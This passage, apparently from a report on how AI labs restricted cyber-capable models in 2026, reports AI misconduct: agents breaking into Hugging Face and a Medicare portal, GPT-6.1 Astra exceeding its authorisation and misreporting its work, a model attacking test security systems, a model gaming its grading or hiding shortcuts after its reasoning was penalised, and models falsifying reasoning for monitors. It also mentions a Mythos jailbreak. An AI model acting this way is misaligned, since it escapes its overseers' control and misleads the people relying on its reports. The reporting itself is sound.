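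OpenAI's restricted model is in some tension with Altman's criticism, but he had not reversed himself, because OpenAI kept its best model on sale and limited only the version with fewer refusals. OpenAI had also argued openly against Anthropic's method, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Both remarks came a week after Anthropic had chosen its partners, and they seem clearly to be replies.

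The evidence that OpenAI had its own plan is strong. Besides the February programme, OpenAI had begun hacking-specific safety training with GPT-5.2 and had rated GPT-5.4 High for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, all before GPT-5.4-Cyber. The 7 April report is weaker evidence than it looks, because its anonymous source spoke on the day of a rival's big announcement and may have wanted OpenAI to seem prepared. The source's description also fits GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was a modified version of a model already on sale. OpenAI may already have had the stronger model and released a weaker one first to have something to announce that week.

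If OpenAI copied anything, it was probably the timing and the presentation. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on 16 April, lists 17 organisations that had joined the company's programme. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. The overlap doesn't prove much, because big banks and security firms are the obvious participants in any such scheme, but publishing a list of famous names nine days after Anthropic did looks like an attempt to keep up.

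In February, when hacking by AI wasn't in the headlines, a close observer of the industry had missed OpenAI's programme. Anthropic's warning made the subject news, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, because it could now present two months of existing work to a much larger audience. OpenAI took advantage of the attention, but this isn't hollow copying, because its programme already existed and it played the warning down. The first principle in its April post, "democratized access", is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's message.

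Later in the year Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In April Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, had urged Anthropic to release Mythos with safeguards that refused too much or passed risky requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding models. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Fable 5 as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos, which Anthropic still offered to very few users. In October Anthropic reorganised its access for security professionals into three levels and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

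That arrangement is closer to OpenAI's than to the original Glasswing, but the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Anthropic had already said in April that it would set up a verification programme for professionals whose legitimate work the new safeguards blocked, and in 2025 it had offered vetted organisations exemptions from its biology filters. Any lab that filters dangerous answers will also block some legitimate experts and need a way to give them access.

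### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

Anthropic backed its warning with an unusual amount of material. Its 244-page *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

The company also described flaws that Mythos Preview had found and maintainers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

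Publishing most of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic said it had found would have helped attackers. For many of these, Anthropic instead released a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. In practice, nobody can later write a different document that produces the same string. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can confirm that it had them in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash how serious the flaw is.

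Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. For example, an attacker first has to notice that a program mishandles an overlong input, and then has to craft an input that makes the program run the attacker's own commands. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the second skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release of Mythos Preview. In internal tests, the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one.

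The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, checked this within weeks. It gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to take over, a 32-step task that it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result may not carry over to a well-protected company.

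The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview alongside GPT-5.5. The first three rows below come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and its earlier post, except for one GPT-5.5 figure from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. The last row is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
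|---|---|---|---|
| Took over the company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower" | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| Solved the six longest puzzles (over eight hours for a person) every time | Not reported | All six | Five |
| Months ahead of the trend in hacking ability | Close to GPT-5.5 | About 7 | About 3 |

GPT-5.5 took over the network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good models more than a third of the time. The second attack is better evidence that Mythos was ahead.

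Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit flaws, into a single index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend and that GPT-5.5 was 1 to 5 months ahead. The ranges overlap a little, but Epoch concludes that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws. According to Epoch, many people thought otherwise in the spring because some had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos and others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

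CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash programs using 1,507 old flaws, is no longer an informative benchmark. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent and Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, a gap of about 27 flaws. Epoch found that roughly 5 percent of the descriptions, or about 75, are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the benchmark's remaining faults are larger still. The scores are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had caught up. On a harder test by the company Irregular, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 percent.

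The case that Mythos was far better than earlier models at *finding* flaws is much weaker. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

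Two attempts to compare Mythos with other AI tools support this doubt. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it in a large program, so this does not fully replicate Anthropic's result. The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, tried Mythos on their own software and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the AI tools they had used before. But those tools had already checked curl, which makes it about the hardest place to find new flaws, and Mythos could still find many in neglected software.

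Security specialists were calmer than officials. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some of them thought the wider response was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results. Rob Wiblin, who had made a video explaining Mythos for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

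Anthropic's warning therefore holds up well on exploiting flaws but only partly on finding them, even though its announcement gave the most prominence to the "thousands" of flaws it had found. Epoch thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious. That is useful to a defender with a small team, but it is less alarming than an ability to find flaws that nobody else can.

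OpenAI offered less evidence in April, but it also claimed less. It didn't describe GPT-5.4-Cyber as a leap in ability, and it gave the model to the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for testing. It said its existing safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for stronger models. It acted on that belief when it put GPT-5.5, which could sometimes take over a simulated network, on general sale.

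After GPT-5.5's release, sceptics pointed out that it hadn't led to a catastrophe, so perhaps Anthropic could have released Mythos with safeguards in April too. A few weeks without a catastrophe are limited evidence, and Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. Anthropic said its safeguards weren't ready, and it followed through by releasing a model of the same class with new safeguards after nine weeks. A lab that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to set a condition it might have to meet.

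### What withholding the model earned

The warning brought Anthropic a lot of attention from powerful people. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Axios reported that large companies and governments were pressing for access because they wanted to know what they would face once attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and it offered to help governments assess the risks.

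Glasswing was also a sales channel. After using up $100 million in free credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The credits would probably have cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because running the model likely costs less than the list price. The participants included some of the world's largest buyers of software, and three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sold access to the model through their cloud services.

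Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was extra income. A general release would have brought in money from everyone else starting in April, so withholding the model cost Anthropic about nine weeks of those sales. The model was finished, and its partners had already been using it for several weeks. Under the six questions, withholding it was a real sacrifice, and a larger one than that of OpenAI, which left its main products on the market. However, the sacrifice was short, and income from paying customers offset part of the loss.

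People who see such warnings as marketing can point to all this, though a true warning would have brought the same benefits. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, objects that the leaders of AI companies were warning of catastrophe before they had companies, and that experts outside the large companies are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. These points are about extinction, so they bear more on whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere in general than on whether they described Mythos accurately. The British tests are better evidence of the latter.

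The public also benefited, since the organisations in Glasswing found and recorded flaws much faster than before, whether because of the model or the money. A head start like this is valuable only while attackers lack equivalent tools. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models were catching up anyway. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a joint warning that week, and Uren took them to believe that nobody could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands any longer. In April, Anthropic had likewise given the coming spread of these abilities as its reason for urgency.

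Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison sells no model that competes with Anthropic's and had no part in the launch, so the judgement is more credible than a partner's testimonial, though it came before any outside test.

### The export controls of June

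On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying with a Commerce Department order. The order used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign countries, to bar all foreign nationals from the two models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg (2026), in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*), including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

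Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic said it disagreed with the government but complied. The government did not publish the order at the time, so lawyers had to analyse it from Anthropic's description, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains.

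According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report describing a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House worried that China might gain access to the model. Amazon was a launch partner in Glasswing and sold Anthropic's models, so if the account is right, one of Anthropic's closest partners found the jailbreak and told the government about it.

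On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's two best models had been unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic's loud warnings may have helped bring about the government's order. A government has little reason to stop foreigners from using a model that nobody thinks is dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months explaining why this family of models was dangerous. But the reported trigger was a specific failure of its safeguards. Anthropic's relations with the administration were also already bad before Mythos. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

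The episode makes it harder to believe that warnings of danger are simply good for business. Alexander thinks they would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot, and an order that takes a company's newest product off the market in its first week illustrates the point fairly well. However, Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, and a cynical strategy can still go wrong. The sales it knowingly gave up in the spring are therefore better evidence about its motives than the loss in June.

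The order changes the likely consequences of a warning for other labs. By Spence's reasoning, this makes warnings less informative, because such an order hurts a lab with a dangerous model on sale far more than a lab that exaggerates the danger of something it couldn't have sold anyway. If labs come to expect such orders, those with the most to warn about will have the strongest reason to keep quiet, unless a law or an outside tester makes them speak.

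### Limits that a government asked for

OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the request to OpenAI and the controls on Anthropic as parts of a de facto licensing system.

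The government's request is enough to explain why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, whatever Anthropic had done with its own models. The limit looks like another case of OpenAI following Anthropic because both labs had now restricted a leading model. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it was dealing with a government willing to take a competitor's best models offline. That is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, whether or not a statute backed the request.

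Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence, because its April warning helped put the release of new models on the White House's agenda. One lab can change another's conduct this way without being copied. The limit on GPT-5.6 is not evidence of caution at OpenAI, nor are the weeks in June when Anthropic's models were offline evidence of caution at Anthropic, because neither lab could have avoided these sacrifices.

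Google began a limited pilot of its own security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. By then it had spent three months inside a rival's restricted release as a Glasswing partner. OpenAI's programme was five months old, and the government had just shown what it might do about a model whose safeguards failed. Google could have borrowed the idea from either lab, wanted to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received, or judged that its model needed the same precautions. The date doesn't favour any of these explanations, because by the summer everyone expected a limited release for a model built to find security flaws.

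## OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Google's delayed Gemini 4 Argon, 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI publicly slowed its work on an unfinished model, Astra, because the model might be too good at hacking. It released Astra in early September, then announced on 28 September that it had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first gave outside access only to security specialists. Google had opened its programme for those specialists four weeks earlier, and it released Argon widely after 13 days, so it was probably not following OpenAI, although it looked that way.

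### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in programming and hacking. The night before the announcement, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, a level above the High rating it had given earlier models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

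OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that model was already finished, while OpenAI's pause restricted its own researchers.

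On 18 August, OpenAI described the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a serious breach, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wrote that the security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no sum of money, but leading labs are always short of computing power and research time.

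OpenAI had published almost no evidence of the danger by then. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and gave its reasons. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently publicized flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in one of its attacks. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file.

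These were OpenAI's own tests, but it was reporting the two new flaws to V8's maintainers, who could confirm that they were real.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still worked. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

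In April, Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach to Mythos as "fear-based marketing", but four months later his company issued a similar warning. OpenAI probably wasn't copying Anthropic, though. OpenAI's framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also promised from the start that it would eventually release Astra (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026), and it did so within a month.

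### Accidents and calls to slow down

OpenAI's two-week training pause followed an accident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. A month earlier, one of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Hugging Face break-in explains the pause better than Astra's test results do.

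OpenAI used the break-in to design a new test. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

Other labs had similar accidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) mentions recent breaches involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the model's test wrongly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

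A voluntary delay could also help a lab avoid a compulsory one. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, the Trump administration was briefing companies on a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI may have been sincerely worried and also seen this advantage.

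In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the development of the most capable models. He proposed limits on the speed of improvement, common safety standards, independent evaluation, and closer coordination between companies and governments. Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal, according to *模型太强而不敢发布”？* (刘, 2026).

Endorsements like these are weak signals, but OpenAI had already paused some of its own training that summer, so Altman was supporting something his company had tried on a small scale. OpenAI had also used "pacing" in the title of its August post, weeks before Amodei's essay, which Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, says is about "pacing the frontier". If either lab borrowed the word, it was Anthropic, but the word is common, and Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June.

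On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress that a speed limit could use. OpenAI published some of its internal figures, and Altman said he hoped the industry could agree on common limits. Publishing the figures gave competitors information that OpenAI had kept secret, which is a stronger sign of commitment than an endorsement. But OpenAI didn't propose to stop on its own at a particular value.

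### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on Monday 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation that day (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had designed the model to handle harder tasks with less human help, and had planned to release it in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

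Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised or for telling the user accurately what it had done. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of both. Jain said it had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy.

The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and it also deletes files from another. If the agent reports the deletion, the user can restore the files from a backup. If it says that it only tidied the first folder, the user may not notice the loss until the backup is gone.

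They are also product faults, since few customers would pay for an agent that misreports its work. Labs do cancel models simply because they aren't good enough. Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro earlier in the year because the model missed internal targets, and gave no safety reason. OpenAI could therefore have made an ordinary decision about quality and described it as a safety decision.

OpenAI's public claims had made GPT-6.1 Astra harder to release, whatever its motive. Four weeks earlier, it had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" and emphasised how well that model kept to its instructions. It had also reported that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer after the reviewer rejected an action. If OpenAI had released a successor that was more likely to exceed its instructions, critics could have used these claims against it. Something similar happened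 to the chemical companies in Responsible Care when researchers measured them against their own code.

OpenAI gave little evidence this time. Jain named the two areas in which the model fell short, but the press reports include no scores or description of the tests. By contrast, OpenAI published detailed results before it released GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's sacrifice was real but fairly small. Customers still had new models to buy, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared. But OpenAI did lose a major new model to promote around its upcoming developer conference in San Francisco.

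### Google gives Argon to security specialists first

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Its first outside users were trusted security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, who received it without the usual restrictions on hacking. Google said other users would get the model "as soon as possible", starting with paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but it set no date (Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

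| | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| News of the decision | 28 September | 30 September |
| Danger named | The model exceeds its instructions and misreports its work | People misuse the model for attacks or weapons; hidden instructions hijack it; it acts against its users' wishes |
| Evidence published | A summary of two test results, without scores | Benchmark scores at first, then a long safety report in October |
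| Early access | None announced | Trusted security specialists |
| Length of the limit | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after about seven weeks | 13 days |
| Best model on general sale meanwhile | GPT-6 Astra | Older Gemini models |

News organisations described Google's announcement in very different ways. AFP reported that Google would "withhold" its most powerful model from the public for now, under the headline *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The specialist press treated the announcement as a launch, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) led with the model's abilities.

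AFP had some grounds for its version, because the public couldn't use Argon and Google said that releasing such a capable model safely required a phased approach. But anyone who read only AFP's headline, two days after the news about OpenAI, would have thought that a second lab had found its model too dangerous to release, which Google had not said.

On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying developers and to subscribers on two of its plans (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, and loss of control. Outsiders ran tests in all of these areas except loss of control. Google concluded that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, though it was automating parts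 of it.

Google also published some unflattering results. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. They also reported that in one training run, Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google thus published figures for a problem close to the second fault OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

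### Whether Google was following OpenAI

Google probably couldn't have arranged its limited release in two days. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September, 26 days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the programme gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and similar organisations an early start on finding flaws in their systems. By the time Google announced Argon, the security firm Wiz had used it to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

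Two days was enough time for Google to reword its announcement, but there is no sign that it did. OpenAI described a model that exceeded its authority and misreported its work, while Google's announcement focused on getting Argon to defenders first.

Two weeks later, the overlap was greater. At the wide release, Google said that when Argon meets an obstacle, it asks for human approval instead of finding an unsafe way round. That is close to what GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to do, so Google may have emphasised it because of the publicity about OpenAI's model. But Google also had its own reason to emphasise it, because the Free Press Journal had reported that Gemini hacked three real companies during one of Google's security tests.

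A government process also gave Google a reason to wait. Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access before release, which allowed up to 30 days, so a 13-day wait would fit. Google's earlier plans, rather than the scheme, explain why it chose security specialists as the first users. It had been running a limited pilot of another security model since July.

Google may have borrowed the idea of giving defenders an early start from the spring's restricted cyber models. It had been a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and giving vetted specialists a version with fewer restrictions also resembles OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. If Google copied either programme, the copying had substance, because it adopted a working safety measure and later added a detailed report. However, Google gave up much less than Anthropic did, since its limit lasted 13 days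 and Anthropic's lasted about nine weeks.

### Doubts about Argon's quality

Google may have had another reason to start with a small group. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees were disappointed with the model. They said it did well on benchmarks but struggled with some real programming tasks, especially designing user interfaces for websites and apps. Two people familiar with Argon thought Google had focused too much on benchmark scores (鲍, in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*).

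Google had not released a new flagship since Gemini 3 in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that some engineers blamed the company for neglecting programming ability. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* summarised an earlier Bloomberg report, which attributed the delay to programming results below Google's goals. If Argon had the same weakness, a limited release for safety reasons would have sounded better than another missed deadline.

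Google defended Argon and called the claims about its programming ability inaccurate, as Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. The company referred Bloomberg to remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said the previous week that he had the utmost confidence in his team. Employees also disagreed with each other. One who knew the model's development said people inside Google broadly agreed that it was among the best, and denied that it had trouble with messy, real programming work.

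The later release counts against the idea that Google was hiding a poor model. Thirteen days is probably too little time to fix a serious weakness in programming, yet Google then sold Argon to programmers, who would be the first to notice such a weakness. Google also badly needed a success, so each extra day of delay hurt the company.

Google may instead have chosen to begin where the model was strongest. One of Bloomberg's sources considered Argon competitive in security, and Google said the model had beaten OpenAI's Astra on one test of security skills (凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026)). Security specialists were therefore likely to be impressed. That choice could both protect the public and show the model at its best, and nothing Google has published shows which aim mattered more to it.

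### What independent scientists thought

Scientists outside the companies mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision but thought a company shouldn't make such a decision alone. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, collected several reactions the next day (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would defend a carmaker that sold a car with unreliable brakes. He considered the danger real, because agents increasingly have access to files, accounts and outside services, and groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. But he pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

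Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" and asked for independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed may leave the underlying problem in place. This concern applies to any replacement OpenAI developed quickly. A better score on the same two tests would show only that GPT-6.2 Astra had learned to pass them. OpenAI would also need to show that the model behaves well in situations its training hadn't covered.

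The scientists disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw real momentum for it among the leading developers. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable rules instead. Baronchelli wanted to slow the release of models with unresolved risks but continue the research needed to understand them.

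Newman-Griffis's complaint is fair about the industry but less fair about OpenAI that summer, when it paused training and cancelled a model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company considerable credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A lab that voluntarily stops one release can decide not to stop the next. In November OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it didn't give them the power to decide whether a model is released.

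### Models that stay inside the labs

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the safety problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

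Sceptics could see this as more advertising, and 刘 notes that some people regard such warnings as boastful marketing. Anthropic had recently gone public, and a reputation for astonishing unreleased models could be valuable on the stock market. But some of the employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. The report is therefore better evidence that staff are sincerely worried than another statement from a chief executive would be. It is weaker evidence that their worries are justified, because the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models.

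Outsiders can check some of the claims about how powerful these models are. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. There is no comparable public evidence for the claims that these models are hard to control.

In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports that point, because unreleased models carried it out. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's customers from the model, but doesn't by itself prevent an accident inside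 the company.

Some insiders favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently and selling only products based on them. Withholding a model is normally a sign that a lab takes safety seriously, because the lab loses money by not selling it. If the lab can use the model for its own research while its competitors cannot, it loses much less and may even come out ahead, so the decision to withhold is weaker evidence of seriousness.

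*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before making the announcement. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

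The two labs coordinated, so asking which one imitated the other makes little sense. They had made similar discoveries with similarly capable models, so their claims had a common cause. If one had announced its discovery alone, the other might have felt pressure to publish its own to share the credit. A joint statement let both claim the discovery while keeping the methods secret.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also supported the claim. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The comparison with secret software flaws, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation rejected for GPT-2, works much better for cryptography because organisations can replace the weak algorithms with newer standards that the discoveries don't affect.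 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

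## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

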